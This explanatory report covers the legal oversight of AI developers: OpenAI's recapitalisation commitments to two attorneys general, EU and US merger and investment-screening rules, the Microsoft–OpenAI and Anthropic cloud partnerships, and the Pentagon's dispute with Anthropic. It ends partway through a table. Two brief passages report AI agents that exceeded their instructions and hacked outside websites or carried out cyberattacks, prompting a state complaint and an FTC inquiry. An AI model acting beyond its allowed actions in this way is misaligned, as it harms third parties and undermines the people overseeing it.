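The mission clauses require OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit and to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. One of Jennings's lawyers called the Charter a key concession, but Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. The memorandum also restates the Foundation directors' duties to the mission and the public, and their obligation to use the nonprofit for its charitable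 purpose.

OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. The company's certificate of incorporation must include this rule, which replaces the balancing of interests usually required of a public benefit corporation. A contract must give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract and give advance notice of any material change in the committee's authority. A separate clause commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others.

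The memorandum separates the two boards only slightly. The committee's chair cannot be an OpenAI Group director but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its board. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, and so must every member of its audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees. The company must have conflict-of-interest policies, and directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

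OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation reasonable access to research, models and staff without charge. If the two cannot agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, a stricter duty than PBC law imposes. Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that lacks required information does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense.

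The memorandum binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, who reserved all of his rights, and it does not decide any other case. It has no expiry date, and both must consent in writing to end it. They agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and confirmed that there were no side agreements.

OpenAI also promised to keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. The memorandum's introduction mentions jobs, office space and tax revenue as well as charity. Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay among the concessions he had secured, so the state's economic interests were evidently part of the deal.

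Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with conditions very similar to California's. Not For Private Gain's notes match the paragraphs of the two documents, and the numbering suggests that Delaware left out two of the 21 commitments. One is the promise about headquarters, and the other is probably the clause on charitable assets in California, though it could be the list of approval rights. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary lists eight commitments, including safety decisions based only on the mission, the committee's power to halt releases and two Foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reports that Jennings's office would also monitor OpenAI quarterly.

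### Block the plan, demand independence or set conditions

The case for going to court rested on OpenAI's founding documents, which commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to anyone's private gain. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up nonprofit control would breach the directors' duty to the public and contradict the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. This argument was weaker once OpenAI dropped its first plan and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, because an attorney general would then have needed to show that the remaining changes harmed the nonprofit's purpose. Legal experts who spoke to Obsolete, however, thought the burden was on OpenAI to prove that restructuring would advance the mission.

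A lawsuit would also have put OpenAI's funding at risk. Its lawyers told Bonta that many investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure and that others had made their money conditional on changing it. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion around the time the deal closed. But Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping returns at 100 times the money invested did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. Winning in court would only have preserved the 2019 structure, under which the board had dismissed Altman and then had to take him back.

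Obsolete argues that politics mattered more than law. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI had become a powerful company with many lobbyists. Its executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The promise about headquarters fits this explanation, but it does not show that either attorney general gave up a case they expected to win.

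Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. There was a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that letting the same people serve on both of OpenAI's boards created "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked both offices to reject the revised plan.

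OpenAI's lawyers answered that OpenAI was not converting the nonprofit or selling control of it, and that the health-care cases relied on a California statute that did not apply. They also described most of the nonprofit's directors as independent. That does not really address the overlap between the boards, because a director can be independent of management and still owe duties to both organisations.

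An independent charity could have taken two forms. One that received only money or ordinary shares would have been free of OpenAI's management, but it could not have stopped a model's release, and the attorneys general would have lost their means of influencing that decision. A charity with new directors and the controlling shares would have kept the power to stop a release, but this arrangement would have been much harder to obtain, because OpenAI's current board would have had to hand over the company or lose in court.

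Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she wanted the original mission to continue and the nonprofit to have enough money to pursue it. She and Bonta set conditions that got them specific commitments without a trial and let them sue later, an option about which Jennings said, "I'm not shy." Not For Private Gain, which had wanted them to block the change, still thought the outcome went against OpenAI's mission but was a substantial improvement on the first plan. It also thought that regular meetings and written duties might lead to more active supervision than before, although the nonprofit now controlled less of the business.

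The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. In return it received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if OpenAI Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, an invented figure, and that the business eventually produces V trillion dollars for its owners. The nonprofit would once have received V − 1 and now receives 0.26V. The old terms are better for it only when V exceeds about 1.35:

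| Total value for owners | Nonprofit under the old caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The calculation leaves out the warrant, future dilution and the nonprofit's small capped stake. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the number of shares in the warrant, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. Moelis presumably had better information. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, because the warrant's value depends on rapid growth.

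### Where the agreement could give way

If the Foundation's board gave up the Class N shares, the Foundation would lose its approval rights and its power to appoint directors. The notice clause does not mention surrendering the shares, but doing so would probably count as consenting to a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general. The memorandum gives him no veto, but he could use the notice period to examine the transaction and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it, arguing that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission.

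Other shareholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's certificate allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Assuming one vote per share and the stakes of October 2025, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have to vote for removal if the Foundation did not support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, fewer than eight-tenths would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

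The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security" issues, a term the memorandum does not define. The term includes everything the committee's members do in that role, so the rule clearly covers halting a dangerous model. It is less clear whether the rule covers other decisions, such as bringing forward a launch to beat a competitor, leaving less time for testing. OpenAI Group's directors could call this a commercial decision and weigh shareholders' interests, while the committee could call it a safety decision and demand a delay. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

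Outsiders can't easily check the committee's powers because the memorandum refers to "current practice" and to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee but that much depends on its members and their relationship to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and experts. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) treats adequate staffing as a duty under the memorandum, but no clause requires it.

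OpenAI Group also judges some matters in which it has an interest. Its board decides which of its directors are independent, and its chief compliance officer helps train the directors who are supposed to oversee the company. Obsolete counts four of the eight directors then on OpenAI Group's board as plausibly not independent. One is Altman, whom the memorandum's test excludes as an employee, and the other three run businesses with possible commercial ties to OpenAI. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

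Bonta's promise not to object rests on information from OpenAI and its advisers, including the assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The promise holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. If it did leave some out, Bonta could still object, but the recapitalisation is complete, and unwinding it would affect thousands of employees and investors who had no part in the omission. The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties for a breach, so a court would have to decide on a remedy. Bonta can hire experts at OpenAI's expense only for transactions that require 21 days' notice, not for routine checks of the information OpenAI provides. He and OpenAI have since come into dispute over access to information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 under unfair competition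 and nuisance law, accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation into cyberattacks by its AI agents.

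## Deciding when an investor or partner has control

Charity law let Bonta and Jennings set conditions for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but gave them no power over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the business the nonprofit controls. Merger law determines whether an investment like that amounts to control. The European Commission must establish that someone has gained control before it can review a deal's effect on competition. American authorities, however, can oppose the purchase of even a small stake if it threatens competition, whether or not the buyer gains control.

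### Decisive influence and turnover in the EU

The EU Merger Regulation (European Union, 2004) applies to "concentrations", meaning mergers and other lasting changes of control. Someone controls a company if rights, contracts or any other means give them "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over it. This can come from owning or having the right to use the company's assets, or from rights over who sits on its governing bodies, how those bodies vote or what they decide. Because the possibility is enough, unused powers count, as they do for CFIUS. The change must also last. A bank that buys shares to resell them within a year does not acquire control, provided it doesn't use its votes to steer how the company competes.

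Under the Commission's guidance on the Regulation, a shareholder with less than half of the votes can have control if the other owners are so scattered that it usually wins at shareholder meetings. A veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments can also give it control. A supplier rarely gains control through a contract alone, but in exceptional cases, very important long-term supply agreements or loans, combined with a link such as a shareholding, can give it decisive influence. A cloud company that funds a developer and rents it computing power comes closest to this description.

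Even a clear change of control goes to the Commission only if the companies' annual sales, or turnover, are large enough. A deal qualifies in either of two ways:

- The companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU.
- Their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €2.5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €100 million in the EU. In each of at least three member states, the companies must also have more than €100 million together, and at least two of them more than €25 million each.

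Neither applies if every company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in one and the same member state.

The thresholds don't take the price of the deal into account, so they can miss the purchase of an AI developer that is worth a great deal but doesn't yet have many customers. Suppose a cloud company with €200 billion in sales, many of them in Europe, pays €20 billion for a model developer that sells €60 million of services a year in the EU. The purchase meets neither set of thresholds, because only one of the two companies has more than €100 million of EU sales. If the cloud company waited until the developer's EU sales reached €300 million, it would need the Commission's approval for the same purchase at the same price.

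When a deal qualifies, the companies must notify the Commission and normally wait for its decision before completing the deal. The Commission must prohibit a deal that would "significantly impede effective competition", for example by creating or strengthening a dominant position. It can instead accept commitments and make them conditions of approval. It can also demand documents, conduct interviews and inspections, and fine companies that break the rules.

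### What the Illumina ruling changed

Under Article 22 of the Regulation, a member state can ask the Commission to examine a deal below the turnover thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition on that state's territory. The member state has 15 working days to ask, counted from notification or, where no notification is necessary, from when it learns of the deal.

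From 2021 the Commission encouraged member states to refer deals that their own authorities had no power to review. It used this approach against Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company that was buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in Europe. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a national authority cannot refer a deal that its own merger law does not let it examine. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, acknowledged in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024) that the judgment had invalidated the approach, which was meant to cover highly valued start-ups with little turnover.

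Vestager noted that countries without any merger control, such as Luxembourg, can still refer deals to the Commission. So can countries whose own rules cover a deal, either through thresholds based on its price or the companies' market shares or through a power to "call in" deals below the usual thresholds. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, and referred it to the Commission, which approved it in December 2024. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

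Under the Court's 2023 Towercast judgment, national authorities can also challenge a completed merger as an abuse of a dominant position, but only if the buyer was already dominant. Vestager preferred reviews before completion because they are quicker and more effective and give companies more certainty.

### Harm to competition in the United States

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying any part of a company's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The government does not have to prove control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, which bought du Pont's paints and fabrics. Shares bought solely as an investment are exempt, unless the owner uses them to reduce competition.

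The duty to notify is narrower. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the figures that took effect on 17 February 2026. A buyer of voting shares or assets worth more than $535.5 million must generally file and then wait before completing the deal. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, a filing is required only if the parties are also large enough, which broadly means that one has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. Filing fees range from $35,000 to $2.46 million. The FTC and the Justice Department can still challenge a smaller deal, or one that has already closed, if they find out about it.

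Several common features of AI deals fall outside the filing rules. Buying non-voting shares does not trigger a filing, and neither does hiring people or taking a licence that leaves the owner free to license others. Buying a stake in a limited liability company can trigger a filing only if the stake gives the buyer a right to at least half of the company's profits, or at least half of its assets if it closes. OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company when Microsoft made its large investments, so the size of those investments did not by itself decide whether Microsoft had to file.

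Section 8 of the same act bars anyone, with certain exceptions, from being a director or officer of two competing corporations that each have more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026). The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200. The government does not have to show that the shared director harmed anyone. But a non-voting board observer is neither a director nor an officer, so the wording could allow a competitor's representative to listen in on board meetings.

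### Microsoft and OpenAI under both systems

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, an arrangement the companies renewed in 2023. Press reports cited in the FTC staff's study put Microsoft's total investment at $13.75 billion by October 2024 and the cap on its share of the profits at $92 billion. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". After Altman returned, Microsoft gained an observer's seat on OpenAI's board.

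Microsoft and OpenAI did not notify the European Commission of their partnership, but the Commission examined it anyway. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024), a policy brief by the Commission's competition staff, reports the preliminary conclusion that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis, even after Altman returned and Microsoft received the observer's seat. Vestager described this more firmly, as a decision that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. She added that the investments would not require merger review as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners.

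The Commission has published little of its reasoning, but the public facts suggest that Microsoft did not have legal control of OpenAI. Microsoft appointed no directors, its observer could not vote, and it had no known veto over OpenAI's budget or chief executive. The best argument for control was that OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and most of its money, and that Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and keep using its technology. This gave Microsoft great influence for a few days in November 2023. But the EU test requires a lasting ability to decide a company's strategy, and the formal independence of OpenAI's board counted against that. The unpublished contracts might change this assessment.

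Vestager was not entirely satisfied either, and warned in June 2024 that such partnerships must not become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence" (ABC News, *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*). The Commission then turned to the rules on anticompetitive agreements, which apply whether or not one partner controls the other. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission was asking Microsoft's rivals whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competition.

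British law sets a lower threshold, "material influence" over a company's policy. In March 2025, the UK's competition authority found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but that this had not increased to outright control, so no new merger had occurred.

US authorities never issued a comparable finding. The FTC studied the partnership, and press reports in late 2024 described a wider investigation of Microsoft that included its AI business, but neither led to a public challenge to the investment. While under scrutiny, Microsoft gave up the observer's seat in July 2024, though it said it would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners. Earlier, Reid Hoffman had been a director of both companies for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's board in March 2023. The FTC's staff recorded this without calling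 it unlawful. Whether section 8 applied would have depended largely on how much the two companies competed during those years.

The partnership has loosened since. In January 2025, Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity became a right of first refusal, and Microsoft gave up that right in the October 2025 recapitalisation. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the latest amendment, made in April 2026.

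| Term | When the Commission examined it | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | Capped rights to profits | About 27% of the shares |
| Board | Non-voting observer until July 2024 | No observer's seat |
| Cloud | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, was the exclusive provider | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| Technology licence | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
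| Revenue sharing | Payments in both directions | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft kept its 27% stake through the April changes. Quartz (2026) puts OpenAI's payment rate at 20% and reports that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

Under the EU test, these changes make it harder to argue that Microsoft controls OpenAI, because exclusivity was the strongest evidence of dependence. A 27% stake could be decisive in a company with scattered shareholders, but the Foundation appoints every OpenAI director. OpenAI still depends on Microsoft to some extent. In October 2025 it committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, which gives Microsoft bargaining power separate from its votes.

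American law could put more emphasis on Microsoft's equity stake. Opening OpenAI's products to other clouds reduces the risk that the partnership shuts out Microsoft's cloud rivals. But Microsoft also develops its own models, and because it owns more than a quarter of OpenAI's equity, it recovers some of what it loses when a customer chooses OpenAI instead. That gives it less reason to compete hard, and the April amendment did not change the stake. A future increase might not require a filing, because it is unclear whether shares count as voting shares under the filing rules when someone else appoints the directors.

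### What the FTC's staff found in the contracts

The most detailed public evidence on these arrangements is still the FTC staff's January 2025 study. The FTC required Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to answer its questions. It picked their three partnerships because, according to press reports, they were the largest of their kind.

Besides rights to advance notice and consultation, the staff found terms that affected the developers' freedom to run their own businesses. One developer effectively could not launch a model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, or reserve much better models for its direct customers. In internal documents, at least some of the companies had considered whether the cloud partner might one day buy the developer outright, though others were less keen on the idea.

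The cloud companies also learned a lot about partners they compete with. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another arrangement placed employees in the partner's teams, and a company called them the main way to pass on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. None of this is control in the EU sense, but a developer may find it hard to surprise a competitor that can see its sales and has employees in its teams.

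Leaving a partnership can be difficult for reasons that do not appear in a shareholder register. Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon and Google rent out chips of their own design but do not sell them, so a developer that builds its software around those chips must rewrite part of it to leave. The developer may also have to pay fees to move its stored data. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and its public code suggests it was still moving 17 months later.

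A cloud company can leave the partnership more easily than the developer can. One cloud company reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computing capacity to others or use it itself. This gives the cloud company some influence in negotiations, even where it has no formal rights.

The study led to no announced enforcement case. It stated that judging harm to competition would require evidence from companies outside the partnerships. The FTC's leadership also changed within days of publication, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

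### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic has taken money from Amazon and Google, which compete in cloud computing. According to press reports cited in the FTC's study, it committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $3 billion on Google's. By early 2025, Google held about 14% of Anthropic in non-voting shares. Its stake was capped by contract at 15%, and it had no right to a board seat or an observer.

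On these facts, neither cloud company would meet the EU test. The trust and the founders have the most important powers, and Anthropic can use each cloud company as an alternative to the other. Amazon probably has the stronger position in practice, because Anthropic helps design Amazon's chips and builds software for them.

American law is stricter about these stakes, at least in principle. Google sells models that compete directly with Anthropic's, and section 7 covers non-voting shares even though the filing rules do not. After a judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the Justice Department asked the court that November to make Google give up its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department withdrew this request in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences for the AI industry, and asked instead for advance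 notice of future investments.

The judge's September 2025 remedy did not require Google to sell its stake, but it did bar Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini AI app as well as for search. The case shows that an authority that has already proved an antitrust violation can ask a court to order an investor to sell its stake in a frontier developer without showing that the stake confers control, or even that it was illegal when the investor bought it.

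### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A large company can also get most of what it wants from a developer without buying any shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, a start-up with its own models and chatbot, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI. Inflection survived but moved into a different business.

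Google and Amazon made similar deals that year. The FTC's staff noted that Google's reported $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, who became one of three leaders of the Gemini project. In Amazon's deal with Adept, Adept's chief executive moved to Amazon to run an AI division. In 2025, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding-tool company, and hire its chief executive and some of his staff.

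The European Commission's staff concluded that the Inflection deal included everything needed to transfer Inflection's market position in models and chatbots to Microsoft. They also gave weight to Inflection's announcement that it was changing its business. The Commission therefore regarded the agreements as a concentration, even though Microsoft had not bought the company.

The Commission never ruled on whether the deal harmed competition. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal, but all withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment. Germany's competition authority later agreed with the Commission that hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for a review there. Inflection's sales were also too small for the Commission to review the deal on its own.

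The FTC also looked into Microsoft's hiring from Inflection. In the United States the difficulty comes earlier, because a company that hires a start-up's staff and takes a non-exclusive licence may not have to notify the authorities. Officials can still investigate under section 7, and would argue that the hiring and the licence together amount to buying the start-up's assets. By then the employees would have been working for the new company for months, and a court could hardly order them to return.

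### Does it matter if these deals escape review?

Critics of the current rules worry about a few companies that supply, fund and compete with everyone else. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant model builders. Businesses paid over $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, and many of these customers compete with their suppliers' own applications. After reports in mid-2025 that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude models. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a rule against unjust discrimination between customers, like those that once applied to railways and telephone companies.

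Evidence from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points the other way, at least for the models themselves. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually stayed in that group for only a few months. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had used their partnerships to stifle competition between models, one would expect fewer new developers and a smaller fall in prices.

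These findings conflict less than they seem to. The OECD counted developers rather than customers, so its figure of 47 developers is consistent with three receiving most of the money. It also acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to find. Ramzanali and Wheeler show that start-ups depend on the leading models, but one supplier cutting off one customer is weak evidence that competition has failed when customers can switch to a growing number of alternatives.

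The stronger case for reviewing partnerships is that a few companies supply the cloud services and chips that developers need. In 2023 three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that most AI developers use. The OECD expects the risks from this concentration to grow. A cloud company with a stake in one developer has a reason to give that developer scarce chips first. If model prices were falling, this preference would not show up in them until developers without such a backer had begun to drop out.

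The rules have changed little. The European Commission began revising its merger guidelines in May 2025 and planned to finish by the end of 2026. The guidelines explain how it judges harm to competition, but the control test and turnover thresholds are in the Regulation, so new guidelines would not bring another deal like Inflection's under the Regulation. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission also decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of the largest online platforms, to generative AI services.

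In the United States, Congress has not changed the section 7 test, and the Trump administration kept the previous administration's 2023 merger guidelines when it took office. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over the dangers of their technology rather than investor control. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the inquiry, which the agency confirmed on 30 September, followed disclosures that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites.

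## Screening foreign investors and the state's own leverage

Investment screening is government review of foreign investments on security grounds. It starts with the source of the money, which competition authorities rarely consider. A fund owned by a foreign state might face a national security review over a 2% stake in an American developer, while an American cloud company can buy a large stake without one.

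### A small stake in an American developer

CFIUS, the US screening committee, treats power over a company's important matters as control, even if that power is never used. The Code of Federal Regulations lists ten kinds of important matters. Some are routine board decisions, such as the budget or a merger. Others are more sensitive at an AI developer, including hiring staff with access to critical technology, setting rules for protecting technical secrets and relocating research facilities.

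An investor does not gain control just by holding certain rights, such as the power to block a sale of all the company's assets or the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage from shrinking. It can even own 20% of the company without having control if it has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

A 2018 law extended CFIUS's powers to some foreign investments that do not give the investor control. The business must deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Treasury Department rules cover an investment in such a business if it gives the foreign investor access to unpublished technical information, a seat on the board (even as an observer), or a say in decisions about the technology or data other than by voting shares.

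These rules cover investors without voting control because they can still do harm. Even a board observer who never speaks hears about training plans and security weaknesses, and could pass them on to a foreign government. A frontier developer would probably come under these rules, if only because its chatbot collects health or financial details from more than a million people.

Suppose that a fund owned by a Gulf state pays $10 billion for 4% of an American developer worth $250 billion. The fund's rights determine whether CFIUS can review the purchase:

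| What the fund gets with its 4% | Does it have control? | Can CFIUS review the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares and ordinary financial reports | No | No |
| The same, plus an observer's seat on the board | No | Yes |
| The same as in the first row, plus access to unpublished training methods | No | Yes |
| A veto over dismissing the chief executive | Yes | Yes |

If a second fund from the same state bought another 4%, CFIUS would consider whether one government controlled both funds, and could treat them as a single investor with 8%.

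Filing is often voluntary, but a fund in which a foreign state has a large interest must file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses, and some investors in critical technology must file whatever the size of their stake. The 4% fund might not have to file. Investors often file anyway, because CFIUS can examine a completed deal that it has not cleared, and the president can order the investor to sell.

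Gulf states already invest in frontier developers. In March 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares carried no voting rights, so on the public facts the purchase closely resembled the case in the first row of the table.

CFIUS can also approve a deal with conditions that give the US government some control over the company. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the conditions included a "golden share" that lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. But CFIUS has little to review if a Gulf state rents data centres to a developer instead of buying shares in it, even though the developer could come to depend on those data centres.

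### National decisions under EU rules

Each EU member state runs its own screening system and makes its own decisions, and the EU has no equivalent of CFIUS. A regulation that has applied since 2020 does not require member states to screen investments, but under it governments share information about them, and the European Commission can give an opinion on an investment that may affect security in more than one country. The government concerned must consider the opinion but can approve an investment that the Commission advises against.

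The EU's revised regulation on screening foreign direct investment will not apply until 17 January 2028. Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved it on 19 May 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 8 June. The final text, Regulation 2026/1386, was published on 26 June and entered into force on 16 July.

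From then on, every member state must screen foreign investments in a common list of sensitive sectors. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among them and reports that the rules also cover foreign investors who buy through an EU subsidiary. The first phase of a review can last at most 45 calendar days, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). Governments must also be able to review deals that nobody notified. According to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland*, they have between 15 months and five years after completion to do so, depending on the country.

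Much will still depend on national law. France already screens investments in AI, but for an unlisted company its rules normally apply only when a non-EU investor gains control or more than 25% of the votes. If a Gulf fund bought 15% of Mistral, an unlisted French model developer, and received a board seat, it might avoid a French review, although CFIUS could review the same rights at an American developer. The revised regulation may narrow this difference, because EU law's definition of foreign direct investment includes stakes that let the investor take an effective part in management.

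If a foreign investor sought a 30% stake in Mistral, the French economy ministry would have to decide whether to approve the purchase. Other governments could comment, and the Commission could give an opinion if, for example, public services in several countries ran on Mistral's models. France could still approve the purchase over their objections. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025, but it is not a foreign investor under these rules because it is based in the EU.

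### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Investment screening does not stop a government from seeking influence over a developer in its own country. In 2026, the US government tried to change Anthropic's terms of business without owning any shares in the company.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely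 contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

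On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. He warned that the Pentagon would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

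Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying the designations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

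A supply chain designation does not change who controls Anthropic. The board could keep its terms if it was willing to lose customers, though the company estimated that the government's measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. An order under the Defense Production Act would have gone further by letting the government decide what Anthropic supplied and on what terms. CFIUS counts power over significant contracts as control, so by its standard the government threatened to take control of one important decision. The government never carried out the threat, and it would still have had no say over who sat on the board.

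### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear cases under one of the laws.

| | Section 3252 of US military law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
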